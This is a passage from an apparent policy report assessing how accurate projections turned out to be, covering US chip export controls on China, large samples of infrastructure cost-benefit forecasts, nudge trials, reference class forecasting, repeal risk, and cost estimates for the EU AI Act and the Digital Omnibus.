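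Critics were right that American companies would lose sales in China. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue there. In 2024 it still earned $12 billion to $15 billion from its H20 chip. In April 2025 the US government blocked the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. The US reversed the ban in July, but Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip, and sales came to only about $50 million in the quarter Nvidia reported in November, according to VectorShift, which summarises earnings calls.

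The H200 followed a similar course. Washington announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales, but by mid-May 2026 no Chinese company had bought one. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Chinese authorities began to admit small numbers in August, granting import licences case by case. NVIDIA's forecast for the next quarter still assumed no revenue from data-centre chips in China. But it sold $2.4 billion worth there that quarter, and in November said that it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

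Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year and said the controls were handing it to Huawei. Nvidia could not count on winning all of that market. It also could not make enough chips to meet demand elsewhere, so it could usually sell the chips it did not sell in China to other buyers. Its revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $96.2 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. The controls have clearly cut Nvidia's Chinese sales, but there is little sign so far that they have cut its total sales. Makers of chipmaking equipment may have fared worse. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that American and allied chip and equipment makers lost substantial revenue, some of which would have paid for research.

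Sources disagree on how much of the market Nvidia has lost. Huang has said that its share fell to zero, and Brookings repeated the figure in June 2026. IDC put the share at 34 percent in the first half of the year, with Huawei at 28 percent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34%* (2026) that this share amounted to 678,000 chips, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted. They could include smuggled chips, which would explain how Nvidia's chips made up a third of the market while its official sales were close to zero.

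The IDC figures also support the critics' forecast that Chinese companies would turn to domestic chips. Huawei shipped more than 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025, and its shipments nearly doubled in a year. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported that domestic designers had passed half of the market. But that share is based on the number of chips, and it takes about seven of Huawei's current chips to match the raw performance of one of Nvidia's best from the previous year, so a Chinese company that replaced those Nvidia chips one for one with Huawei's would lose most of its computing power.

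### The lag of Chinese models

The US controls aimed to hold back China's AI by limiting its computing power. The usual measure is the lag, or how long Chinese models take to match the best American ones. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best of these open-weight models was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. In October, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

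No forecaster in the table predicted how many months China would lag, so neither side can claim a lag of three or seven months as a successful prediction. Supporters of the controls can point out that Chinese models are still behind after four years, while critics can point out that they are only a few months behind.

The effect of the controls is the actual lag minus the lag that would have existed without them, so even an exact measurement of the actual lag is not enough to determine it. If Chinese models are now three months behind and would have been one month behind without controls, the controls added two months. If they would have been a month ahead, the controls added four. The effect could also be zero, or negative if a shortage of chips forced Chinese developers to find more efficient methods they would otherwise have missed.

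Stockpiles also make the controls' early effect look smaller than their later effect. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before a US ban on its sale to China took effect in December 2024. That was enough for one to two million Huawei chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Until 2024, Huawei also illegally obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through a shell company. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, about 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory.

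Smuggling and renting also make the effects of the controls harder to forecast. Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba have reportedly rented Nvidia chips in data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, which the original rules allowed. A forecaster therefore has to specify whether a forecast applies to the controls as written or as enforced. Harrington and colleagues faced the same problem with American workplace rules that companies only partly obeyed. One expert quoted by The Cipher Brief argued that technology to verify a chip's location could reduce smuggling to negligible levels. That forecast may be correct, but it assumes a policy that the United States has not adopted.

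### A policy that kept changing

The controls that forecasters discussed in 2022 no longer exist in the same form. The table lists the main changes since then.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Washington closes gaps in the 2022 rules |
| December 2024 | Washington bans sales of high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | Washington issues the Diffusion Rule |
| April 2025 | Washington blocks the H20 |
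| May 2025 | Washington announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | Washington allows the H20 again, but Beijing then discourages companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | Washington announces that it will allow the H200 |
| August 2026 | Beijing admits the first H200s |
| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200's chip family to China, and Washington restricts remote access |

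The latest rule requires a licence for chips going to data centres anywhere that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, presented the new rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions, but BIS (2026) gives no estimate of its effect. Data on Chinese AI in 2027 will therefore reflect different rules from those in force for most of 2026.

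Each change in the controls gives forecasters an excuse. A supporter whose forecast fails can blame the H20 sales of 2024 or weak enforcement, and a critic can blame the reversal in December 2025. Some of these excuses are fair. For example, McGuire calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That calculation may be right, but it hasn't been tested because exports fell far short of three million. Even at $20,000 a chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales would have covered only 120,000 chips, or 4 percent of that number.

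The outcome depended partly on the Chinese government's decisions, which forecasters on both sides misjudged. McGuire wrote that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. The US then offered a better chip, the H200, but China blocked it for eight more months before allowing in a limited number. The Trump administration had hoped that selling the H200 would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but it did not.

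### Rival accounts of what would have happened

AI Frontiers gives the fullest account of what would have happened without the controls. SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 and probably bought many more with government support, becoming the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. Western companies would have invested less because they expected SMIC to drive down their profits, and Chinese memory makers would also have progressed faster. AI Frontiers concludes that the controls on chipmaking tools greatly slowed Chinese chipmaking, but that the controls on chips had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models by July 2025. The account is plausible, but it does not estimate how many chips SMIC would have made.

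McGuire's work allows a rougher estimate of how much computing power China lost to the chip ban. He judged that China's share of Nvidia's computing power before the controls was almost certainly above 9 percent, and its share of revenue was at least 20 percent. If China had taken 9 to 20 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026, it would have received 2.1 million to 4.6 million, or two to five times Huawei's whole output. The actual loss is smaller, since Chinese companies still obtained hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips of unknown type. The estimate also assumes that Beijing would have let companies keep buying.

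Brookings doubts that assumption, at least since 2025. It argues that the United States reversed itself so often that Chinese officials stopped regarding American chip companies as reliable, and decided to accept somewhat weaker models now in exchange for a strong chip industry later. This is the critics' strongest argument, because it explains why Beijing refused chips that Chinese developers wanted. But Brookings compares Beijing's refusal to its treatment of Visa and Mastercard, which it kept out of the domestic market for years while a Chinese payment network grew, even though no American export ban had provoked it. The comparison suggests that Beijing might eventually have restricted Nvidia anyway, and that the controls brought the decision forward.

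The accounts differ most over whether fewer chips mean worse models. McGuire thinks computing power is the only important part of AI in which America leads, so more of it would let Chinese developers close the gap. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has repeatedly said that computing power is its greatest constraint. It tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. By contrast, AI Frontiers notes that American and Chinese models scored similarly on benchmarks in 2025, and cites reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips may have been idle. Brookings accepts that the controls have left Chinese models months behind, but thinks this hardly matters for most business uses.

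Both positions could be partly right. A developer can have enough chips to train a competitive model but too few to serve it to many users. DeepSeek restricted access to its R1 model in 2025, apparently because it could not meet demand. In that case, the controls would have limited the use of Chinese AI more than its quality, and benchmark comparisons would not capture most of their effect.

### What a forecast in 2022 needed

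Suppose that in October 2022 a supporter of the controls had forecast that Chinese models would be twelve months behind US models at the end of 2026 with the controls and three months behind without them. Suppose also that a critic had forecast four months with the controls and five without, because the controls would make Chinese developers more efficient. A measured lag of three months would count heavily against the supporter's forecast. Nobody could check the forecasts for a world without controls, but each side would have derived both of its numbers from the same theory, so a large error in one would cast doubt on the other.

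Supporters and critics of the controls would also have had to agree on the measure. Huawei is nearly level with Nvidia in IDC's count of chips sold in China, but Epoch AI estimates that it produces about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power. Critics would have chosen the first measure and supporters the second, and both could now claim to have been right. To measure how far Chinese AI models lag behind American ones, they would have had to choose a benchmark and decide whether to compare only publicly available models.

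Forecasts would have needed separate numbers for chips and tools. ITIF supports restricting tools and opposes broad bans on chips, and AI Frontiers found that tool restrictions had a large effect and chip restrictions had little. A single forecast for "the controls" cannot be right or wrong about both. Each number also needed conditions, such as one forecast if Washington licensed more than a stated number of chips and another if Beijing refused them. Few people in 2022 would have predicted that refusal, so some forecasts would have lapsed. That would still have been better than letting each side decide afterwards which changes excused a wrong forecast.

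The end of the memory stockpile now offers a similar test. Epoch AI forecasts that if Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, it will produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, barely more than the 880,000 of 2026. That would be around 1 percent of Nvidia's output. If smuggling and cheaper types of memory do not fill the gap, Huawei's growth should stall. Critics who expect the controls to speed up Chinese production should be able to forecast a higher figure for 2028.

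## What the cases share and what larger samples add

The table compares the seven cases. A realisation rate below 1 is unfavourable for a benefit but favourable for a cost.

| Case | Projection | Later measurement | Realisation rate | Main cause of error | Quality of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home insulation, Michigan | 56m Btu saved per home a year | 17m Btu | 0.31 | Faulty audit model, perhaps poor workmanship | Strong: randomised, but with a wide margin of error |
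| Electronic health records | $81bn saved a year | No national figure; hospital costs rose slightly | None | Potential savings presented as likely ones | Weak: hospital cost data end in 2009 |
| US environmental rules | Total cost of 25 rules | Below forecast for 12, above it for 2 | 0.09 to 5 in a set of 18 rules | Less cleanup than expected, cheaper methods | Fair: few rules, overlapping samples |
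| Cellulosic biofuel | 16bn gallons in 2022 | 0.67bn gallons | 0.04 | Congress set volumes before the technology worked | Good count of gallons, no comparison group |
| US chip factory subsidies | 42,000 jobs by 2027 | 15,000–16,000 by early 2025 | 0.36–0.39, provisional | Most new factories have yet to open | Fair: economists dispute the comparison groups |
| EU data protection | €2.3bn saved a year | None | None | Doubtful count of firms with foreign branches | None for the projected saving |
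| Chip export controls | A larger American lead, size unstated | Chinese models three to seven months behind | None | Rules kept changing | Weak: nobody can observe the lag without controls |

Only the Michigan rate measures a policy's effect against a randomised control group. The biofuel rate includes fuel that companies might have made without the mandate, and its denominator is a target, not a forecast. The chip rate compares jobs that were mostly at existing factories with a promise about new ones. For health records, data protection and export controls, nobody has measured the effect supporters promised.

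### Patterns and exceptions

Projections usually overstated the benefits when governments paid for something or ordered companies to produce it. They also overstated the cost of restricting companies more often than they understated it. In both situations, forecasters had to guess how people would respond. The insulation model did not account for poor workmanship, RAND assumed that hospitals would use their records well, and regulators assumed that firms would comply with a rule by buying existing equipment.

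The direction of these errors is easier to predict than their size. Energy-efficiency programmes in Michigan, Illinois, Wisconsin, Massachusetts and California's schools all saved less than projected, but the share they delivered ranged from 24 to 73 percent. Halving every forecast would have overestimated the savings in California's schools and underestimated those in Massachusetts.

Some projections did not err in the usual direction. Insulation in Oregon's gas-heated homes saved almost twice what the programme had claimed. The European Commission expected far fewer reports of data breaches than authorities received, so it probably underestimated the cost of the reporting rule. McGuire's forecast that Huawei would produce about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 was nearly exact.

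Seven cases also can't show how often projections fail, because famous failures are over-represented among them. Journalists and researchers revisited the $81 billion claim because the savings had not appeared, and projections that come true attract less attention. Projections may also become famous because they are large, and Smith and Winkler's argument about selection implies that the largest estimates are the most likely to be too high.

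### Costs and benefits of 2,062 public projects

Larger samples reduce this problem, because researchers can include every project with usable records. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) studied 2,062 public projects in 104 countries, dating from 1927 to 2013. They compared inflation-adjusted construction costs with the estimates made at the decision to build, and benefits in the first year of operation, such as the number of train passengers, with the forecasts made at that time.

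In the table, 1.40 means the actual figure was 40 percent above the estimate. The last column divides the benefit ratio by the cost ratio and is approximate, because only 327 projects have data on both.

| Type of project | Projects with cost data | Actual cost ÷ estimate | Projects with benefit data | Actual benefit ÷ estimate | Benefit per dollar, relative to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
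| Dams | 243 | 1.96 | 84 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Bus rapid transit | 6 | 1.41 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Rail | 264 | 1.40 | 74 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Tunnels | 48 | 1.36 | 23 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Power plants | 100 | 1.36 | 23 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Buildings | 24 | 1.36 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Bridges | 49 | 1.32 | 26 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Roads | 869 | 1.24 | 532 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

On average, planners underestimated the cost and overestimated the benefit of every type of project, though for buildings the benefit was only 1 percent below forecast. Costs were further from forecast than benefits, which averaged 94 percent of the estimate across the whole sample. Flyvbjerg and Bester concede that this is surprisingly good for an economic prediction. The error is much smaller than in the insulation or biofuel cases.

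In 80 percent of projects, extra benefits did not make up for extra cost. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners who underestimate a project's cost tend to underestimate its benefits too, so the two errors cancel out. Denmark's Great Belt bridge, one of the exceptions, fits his argument. It cost 45 percent more than estimated but produced 90 percent more benefit.

Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that a typical analysis overstates the ratio of benefits to costs by 50 to 200 percent, and that such analyses are "worse than worthless". That range fits dams and railways better than most of their sample. Dividing their average cost and benefit figures for roads gives an overstatement of about 30 percent, and roads make up more than half of the projects with cost data and two thirds of those with benefit data. The average cost overrun for dams is also uncertain, because the article gives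 it as 85 percent in the text and 96 percent in the table.

They attribute the errors to optimism and deliberate misrepresentation. They also acknowledge a possible selection effect, and their data cannot separate the three causes. The data could also understate the problem, because badly run projects are less likely to release their records.

### Measuring the return on the whole project

A cost overrun does not prove that the government was wrong to build. Parra López (2026), in *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals*, argues that the proper test of cost-benefit analysis is to compare estimates of a project's profitability to society made before and after construction. Only that measure combines costs, delays and use, and only it shows whether the analysis led a government to build something it should have rejected.

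Parra López, an economist at the Complutense University of Madrid, collected such figures for 574 transport projects financed by the World Bank and the Asian and Inter-American development banks. The figures were economic internal rates of return, the same kind of figure as society's return on home insulation in Michigan. The World Bank's road projects had a projected return of 35.6 percent and a later estimate of 37.6 percent. The figures for its railways, ports and airports were 29.9 and 29.0 percent. The Asian Development Bank's projects had lower returns, but their projections and later estimates were just as close.

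Projects other than roads still showed some signs of bias. About 64 percent of the World Bank's non-road transport projects earned less than projected, compared with 48 percent of its road projects. But only about 8 percent of the non-road projects had a return below the discount rate, meaning that their costs to society exceeded their benefits. Parra López calculated that if the errors for these projects had matched the averages that Flyvbjerg and Bester found for rail, 41 percent would have fallen below that rate.

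The reply uses a better test, but its measurements are weaker than they look. The banks calculate the later return about a year after construction ends, when most of a road's benefits are still in the future. That return is therefore partly a second projection, like the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of what the 2009 stimulus achieved. The accuracy also came partly from errors that cancelled out, since projects finished about two years late and cost about 11 percent more than estimated, but traffic was slightly higher than forecast.

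Another reason for caution is that cost overruns had almost no relation to changes in the rate of return. The correlation across projects was −0.06, although a project that costs more should have a lower return if nothing else changes. Parra López suggests that incomplete data, reporting errors or benefits outside the traffic figures might explain this, but could not determine which.

The reply undermines the claim that cost-benefit analysis misleads everywhere, but it does not show that national governments' analyses are reliable. Their own reviews are much less favourable. Parra López cites a French review in which 10 of 13 transport projects earned less than expected and five had negative returns. Spain's fiscal watchdog found negative returns on three of four high-speed rail corridors.

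Parra López argues that the difference arises because a development bank appraises projects that others sponsor and must publish a review of the results, and because a bad rating can count against the borrower's next application. A ministry, by contrast, often proposes, appraises and pays for its own project. The explanation is plausible and fits several of the seven cases. For example, companies that sold electronic records sponsored RAND's research, and a trade association commissioned the forecast of 42,000 chip jobs. But development banks finance few technically difficult projects such as high-speed railways, so their record might be better even without these rules. Parra López accepts that the causal link is unproven.

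### From published trials to government programmes

Many projections for new policies start from published research instead of an engineer's estimate. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) tested how well published results predict what happens in government. It studied nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as a reminder letter or a simpler form, that leave the financial incentives alone. Two American teams that design nudges for government agencies provided the results of every trial they had run from 2015 to July 2019. DellaVigna and Linos compared 126 of these with 26 similar trials from academic journals.

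| | Academic journals | Government teams |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
| Take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average increase in take-up | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |

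An official who had used the published average to project the effect of these government programmes would have seen a realisation rate of 0.16.

The main cause was selective publication. Researchers are more likely to write up a trial, and journals to accept it, if the result is statistically significant. A small trial can produce a significant result only if its estimate is large. With the typical academic trial's limit of 6.3 points, an estimate would have to exceed about 4.4 points to count as significant, compared with about 0.6 points in a typical government trial. If the nudge raised take-up by 1.4 points, the academic trial would reach its threshold only when chance made the effect look at least three times its true size. The published average would then come mostly from results that chance had inflated.

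DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result was about a tenth as likely to be published as one with a significant result. Correcting for this reduced the academic average from 8.7 points to 3.2, though with a wide margin of error. In the 2020 paper, they concluded that selective publication, made worse by small samples, could account for the entire gap. In the published version of *RCTs to scale*, from 2022, they lowered this to about 70 percent and attributed most of the rest to differences between the nudges, such as the academic trials' greater use of face-to-face contact and the government teams' greater reliance on letters and emails. Trials with university researchers on the team did no better than the others, so the academics' skill does not explain the gap.

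Selective evidence can distort a projection even if the analyst isn't optimistic. RAND made a similar error in its health records study by leaving out reports that a system had saved nothing. The nudges may still have been good policy, because an extra letter or a redesigned form costs almost nothing. A policy can be worth more than its cost with a realisation rate of 0.16, and an expensive programme may not be worth its cost even with a rate of 0.8.

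### What experts predicted

DellaVigna and Linos also asked academics and people who design nudges for a living to predict the average effects. The median forecast was 6 points for the academic trials, below the actual 8.7, and 4 points for the government trials, almost three times the actual 1.4. Forecasters had apparently adjusted for the different setting, but by much too little.

People who design nudges for a living forecast much more accurately, with a median of 1.95 points for the government trials. They had probably seen results that never reached a journal. Their accuracy supports asking people who have seen many similar programmes succeed and fail, and it weakens the case for relying on academic reputation.

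Forecasters predicted the average result of many trials of a familiar kind, where errors about particular trials cancel out. Predicting the effect of one new law is harder. A specialist on chip export bans, for example, does not have 126 earlier trials to learn from. The practitioners' accuracy on nudges is therefore weak evidence of how well an industry expert will predict the effect of a policy with no precedent.

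### Forecasting from similar projects

Reference class forecasting is meant to give every forecaster the benefit of such experience. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the underlying idea in 1979. They observed that planners focus on the details of their own project and overlook how similar projects turned out. A forecaster using this method works out how far each of a group of similar completed projects missed its estimate, then adjusts the new estimate by those errors.

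The UK government's 2020 report *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* contains data on 355 rail projects. Half of them exceeded their basic cost estimate by 19 percent or more, and a fifth by 60 percent or more. An uplift is a percentage added to the basic estimate to allow for such overruns. If engineers estimate that a new line will cost £100 million, a 19 percent uplift gives a budget of £119 million, which would have about an even chance of being enough. A 60 percent uplift, for a budget of £160 million, would raise that to about four in five.

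The British Treasury began requiring such corrections in 2003, after a review of 50 large public projects found that they cost an average of 38 percent more than estimated. The Treasury published standard uplifts for broad types of project. According to the UK government's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, analysts should use these only when they lack better evidence from similar projects. Homes England, the government's housing agency, says a reference class forecast can replace the standard uplift if analysts can show it is accurate.

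The choice of similar projects matters a great deal, because a broad group mixes unlike projects and a narrow one may contain too few. The 2020 report recommends at least 20 to 30 projects. It comes from a consultancy whose database includes Flyvbjerg's earlier collection, so its results do not independently confirm his.

The report's data on information technology show why correcting every forecast by the average error can mislead. Among 5,303 projects, the median finished on budget, but the average cost overrun was 42 percent because some ran far over. Adding 42 percent to every budget would give most projects far too much money and still leave the worst ones short. The median project also delivered the benefits its planners forecast, while a fifth of projects fell short by 85 percent or more.

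### Whether the corrections improved accuracy

Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that cost overruns averaged 5 percent among 39 large British transport projects approved after 2003, down from 38 percent in the Treasury's earlier review. About 62 percent of the later projects finished within budget, above the government's target of 50 percent.

Most of that fall may have other causes. The earlier review covered many kinds of public project, while Park's sample covered only transport. Park also compared the British projects with 68 in the United States, where planners did not use the method and overruns averaged only 7.7 percent. American budgets are meant to have a 70 percent chance of being enough, so Park adjusted the British budgets to the same standard. On that basis the British projects came in 4.7 percent under budget. The gap of about 12 percentage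 points between the two countries is a better estimate of the method's effect than the 33-point fall, though the countries may differ in other ways.

A larger budget also reduces the overrun, which is fine if the aim is an honest forecast, but it doesn't make the project any cheaper. Individual projects still missed their budgets by a lot, with the British results ranging from 58 percent under to 176 percent over. Park counted only completed projects and measured overruns only from when the design was finished, so cancelled projects and early cost increases are missing.

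Britain's transport department applied the method only to costs during this period, so Park's results provide no evidence that it makes forecasts of benefits more accurate. This is the most important gap for technology policy. The National Audit Office issued its warning about over-optimism in 2013, a decade after the uplifts came in.

In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues review 61 articles and judge the method's cost forecasts favourably overall, with reservations. Many of the tests applied the method to projects whose outcomes were already known, so sponsors had no chance to react to it. The review also describes a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Higher cost estimates would have stopped some good dams as well as some bad ones, and overall the method did not improve the projects' economic performance. Correcting for the average error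 raises the cost estimate for every project in the group, including those whose original estimates were right.

Researchers disagree about whether the method works against deliberate misrepresentation. Park reports that Kahneman thought it would, because the forecast comes from past results rather than the sponsor's claims. Flyvbjerg was less hopeful, and Parra López doubts that uplifts can help when sponsors still gain from a false estimate. For example, a sponsor who knows that officials will add 19 percent can submit an estimate of £84 million for a £100 million project, and the corrected figure will still be £100 million. Kahneman's argument requires an independent body to check the original estimate as well as apply the uplift.

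Flyvbjerg and Bester therefore also want rewards for accurate forecasters and penalties for those who are badly wrong. Investors in a Sydney road tunnel sued over its traffic forecast after traffic came to less than half the predicted level. Such lawsuits threaten consultants who advise investors but pose little risk to ministers who promise jobs.

### Repeal

Reference classes of finished projects also leave out the risk that a government will abolish a tax credit or a regulation, since a project such as a bridge usually stays open once it is built. The seven cases barely show this risk. The closest example is the rule on worldwide chip exports, which the US government abandoned before enforcing it.

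The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 shows how large the effect can be. It offered American households and companies tax credits for electric cars, home insulation, and wind and solar power, many of them until at least 2032. Projections of the law's emissions cuts assumed that the credits would last, but in July 2025 a new Congress cut many of them short. The credit of up to $7,500 for new electric cars ended that September, and the home insulation credit ended in December. New wind and solar farms had to start construction by July 2026 or enter service by the end of 2027 to qualify.

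Buyers could claim the electric car credit on its new terms for two years and nine months instead of ten years. Even if a projection had correctly estimated the same effect for every year, the total would be only 28 percent of the ten-year figure. The government also stops paying when a credit ends, so this low percentage doesn't show whether the credit was good value. A fair test of whether the forecasters understood car buyers would compare only the years in which the credit existed and allow for people who bought early to beat the deadline.

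Official estimates usually assume that a law will stay as written, because analysts are reluctant to predict elections. This assumption is reasonable for comparing bills but makes for poor forecasts. Congress can also extend or enlarge a policy, as the same 2025 law did when it raised the tax credit for chip factories. The Inflation Reduction Act had passed without a single Republican vote, while the Chips Act had support from both parties. A forecaster could have seen that difference in 2022, though two laws are little evidence that support from both parties helps a policy last.

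Even a modest risk of repeal has a large effect on a long projection. If a ten-year credit has a 10 percent chance of repeal at the end of each year, it will last six and a half years on average. A projection that counts all ten years will be about 50 percent too high, even if its estimate for every year is correct.

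## Projections now attached to AI governance proposals

Supporters and opponents of AI rules now cite projections of what the rules will cost companies, what companies would save if governments loosened them, and how much the rules would lower the chance of a catastrophe. Analysts calculated the costs and savings much as the European Commission calculated the savings from the GDPR. Estimates of catastrophic risk have no close precedent in the seven cases, because they concern events that have never happened. Nobody has yet been able to compare any of these projections with the measured effect of a policy.

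The best-documented projections concern the EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. The law bans a few uses of AI and places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants, grade students or decide who gets credit. Developers of these systems must check their training data, keep records, inform users, arrange human oversight, and make the systems accurate and robust.

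### What the AI Act would cost companies

The Commission paid for an estimate of what these five duties would cost. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) considered an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They estimated that its developer would need 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour, or €10,977. They added €12,800 for a fifth of an employee's year, €5,000 for security tests and €500 for extra data. The total was €29,277, or 17 percent of the system's development cost.

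The team then estimated the number of systems by dividing forecasts of EU spending on AI by €170,000, which gave about 390,000 systems in 2025 on the higher of two market forecasts. Because companies already do some of the required work, the team cut its cost estimate by 36 percent for 2025 and by less for earlier years. It also assumed that only 10 percent of systems would be high-risk. The table gives the sum of the team's yearly figures for the higher forecast.

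| Assumptions | Cost in 2025 | Cost over 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All AI systems, and no company already does the work | €11.4bn | €31.3bn |
| All AI systems, allowing for work companies already do | €7.3bn | €24.2bn |
| High-risk systems only (10%), with the same allowance | €0.7bn | €2.4bn |
| The same, plus the cost of certification | €1.5bn | €4.4bn |

The €2.4 billion estimate depends most on the assumed 10 percent share. Renda and colleagues wrote that the real share was unknown and would depend on the legal definition, and the Commission expected it to be between 5 and 15 percent. That range would put the estimate between €1.2 billion and €3.6 billion. The lower market forecast would reduce the €2.4 billion to €1.0 billion.

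Several choices probably made the estimate too low. Most experts at a workshop thought €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists, and the team left out the fees of outside lawyers and consultants. The estimate also appears to count only the systems that companies pay for in a given year, although older systems still need staff to oversee them. It could instead be too high if companies avoid high-risk uses altogether, because they would spend less on compliance, but their customers would lose the products.

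The British government commissioned its own analysis of AI regulation, *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, published in 2023. Its annexes point out that the EU study calculated only compliance costs. The study did not estimate how much of the cost companies would pass on to consumers, whether small firms would suffer more than large ones, or how the rules would affect consumers' trust. A full assessment would also need an estimate of the harm that the rules prevent.

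### The 31 billion euro figure

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, published a much higher figure. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) projected that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent.

The €31 billion matches the top row of the table, which is calculated as if every AI system were high-risk and no company already did any of the required work. CEPS, the Brussels research institute that had led the 2021 study, correctly objected to both assumptions in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). Allowing for existing work lowers the five-year total by less than a quarter, while counting only high-risk systems divides it by ten.

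Mueller also argued that high-risk sectors made up about 35 percent of the economy by value. But the law regulates particular uses of AI, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or decide who is admitted, but not a timetabling program. Even if 35 percent of AI systems were high-risk, the five-year cost would be about €8.5 billion, excluding certification.

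CEPS had a weaker case on small companies. Mueller wrote that a small business might pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, and CEPS answered that its figures were different. It had estimated that a new quality management system, the documented procedures by which a company controls its work, would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. But the 2021 study adds these together and gives a first-year total of up to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees. The maximum for one with 50 employees is €319,000. A company that already has such a system would pay much less.

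The two sides disagreed about how many companies that is. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller said his figure took the cost of quality management systems into account. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI systems already had them, so counting the cost would be misleading. But adding up the study's yearly figures for the five duties gives the €31 billion without that cost.

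The predicted fall in investment also depends on an assumption about how investors respond to higher costs. If a 17 percent rise in the cost of every system reduced investment by 20 percent, the same response would reduce it by about 2 percent if only a tenth of systems bore the cost.

Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would take effect in 2022, and Mueller's five-year period ended in July 2026. No company had to meet the high-risk duties by then, though some spent money preparing for them. Both estimates were therefore wrong about how much companies would spend by a given date, but that isn't evidence for or against €29,277 as an estimate of the cost per system.

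The larger figure is still in use. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026), an opinion article by the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, never explains the €31 billion in its headline. The article gives the association's own estimate as €3.3 billion a year, which happens to equal the 2021 study's upper estimate for the whole world in 2025.

### Savings from loosening the rules

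In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws, and projected that the package would save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. *EU simplification efforts now reach the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Bonini, 2025) mistakenly attributed the €5 billion to the changes to the AI Act alone, as did the German AI Association (2026) in a statement on the AI proposals.

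In the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the AI Act accounts for only about a quarter of the total savings. Adding the one-off savings to three years of yearly savings reproduces the total, using the highest figure wherever the Commission gave a range.

| Change | Saving per year | Saving to 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer cookie banners on websites | €820m | €2,460m |
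| Changes to the AI Act | €429m | €1,288m |
| Lighter rules for custom-made data processing services | One-off | €1,016m |
| Other changes to data and cybersecurity rules | €86m, plus €28m once | €287m |
| Total | | €5,051m |

Two items make up nearly all of the €429 million. One is a duty on companies to ensure their staff understand AI well enough, which the Commission proposed to replace with encouragement from governments. The Commission multiplied the 222,750 EU companies with ten or more employees that use AI by an assumed €1,000 each to get €223 million a year. The €1,000 is little more than a guess. In a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow the AI Act early, 36 percent put the yearly cost between nothing and €10,000. The Commission judged that the average would be much lower, because large companies were over-represented and many would train their staff anyway.

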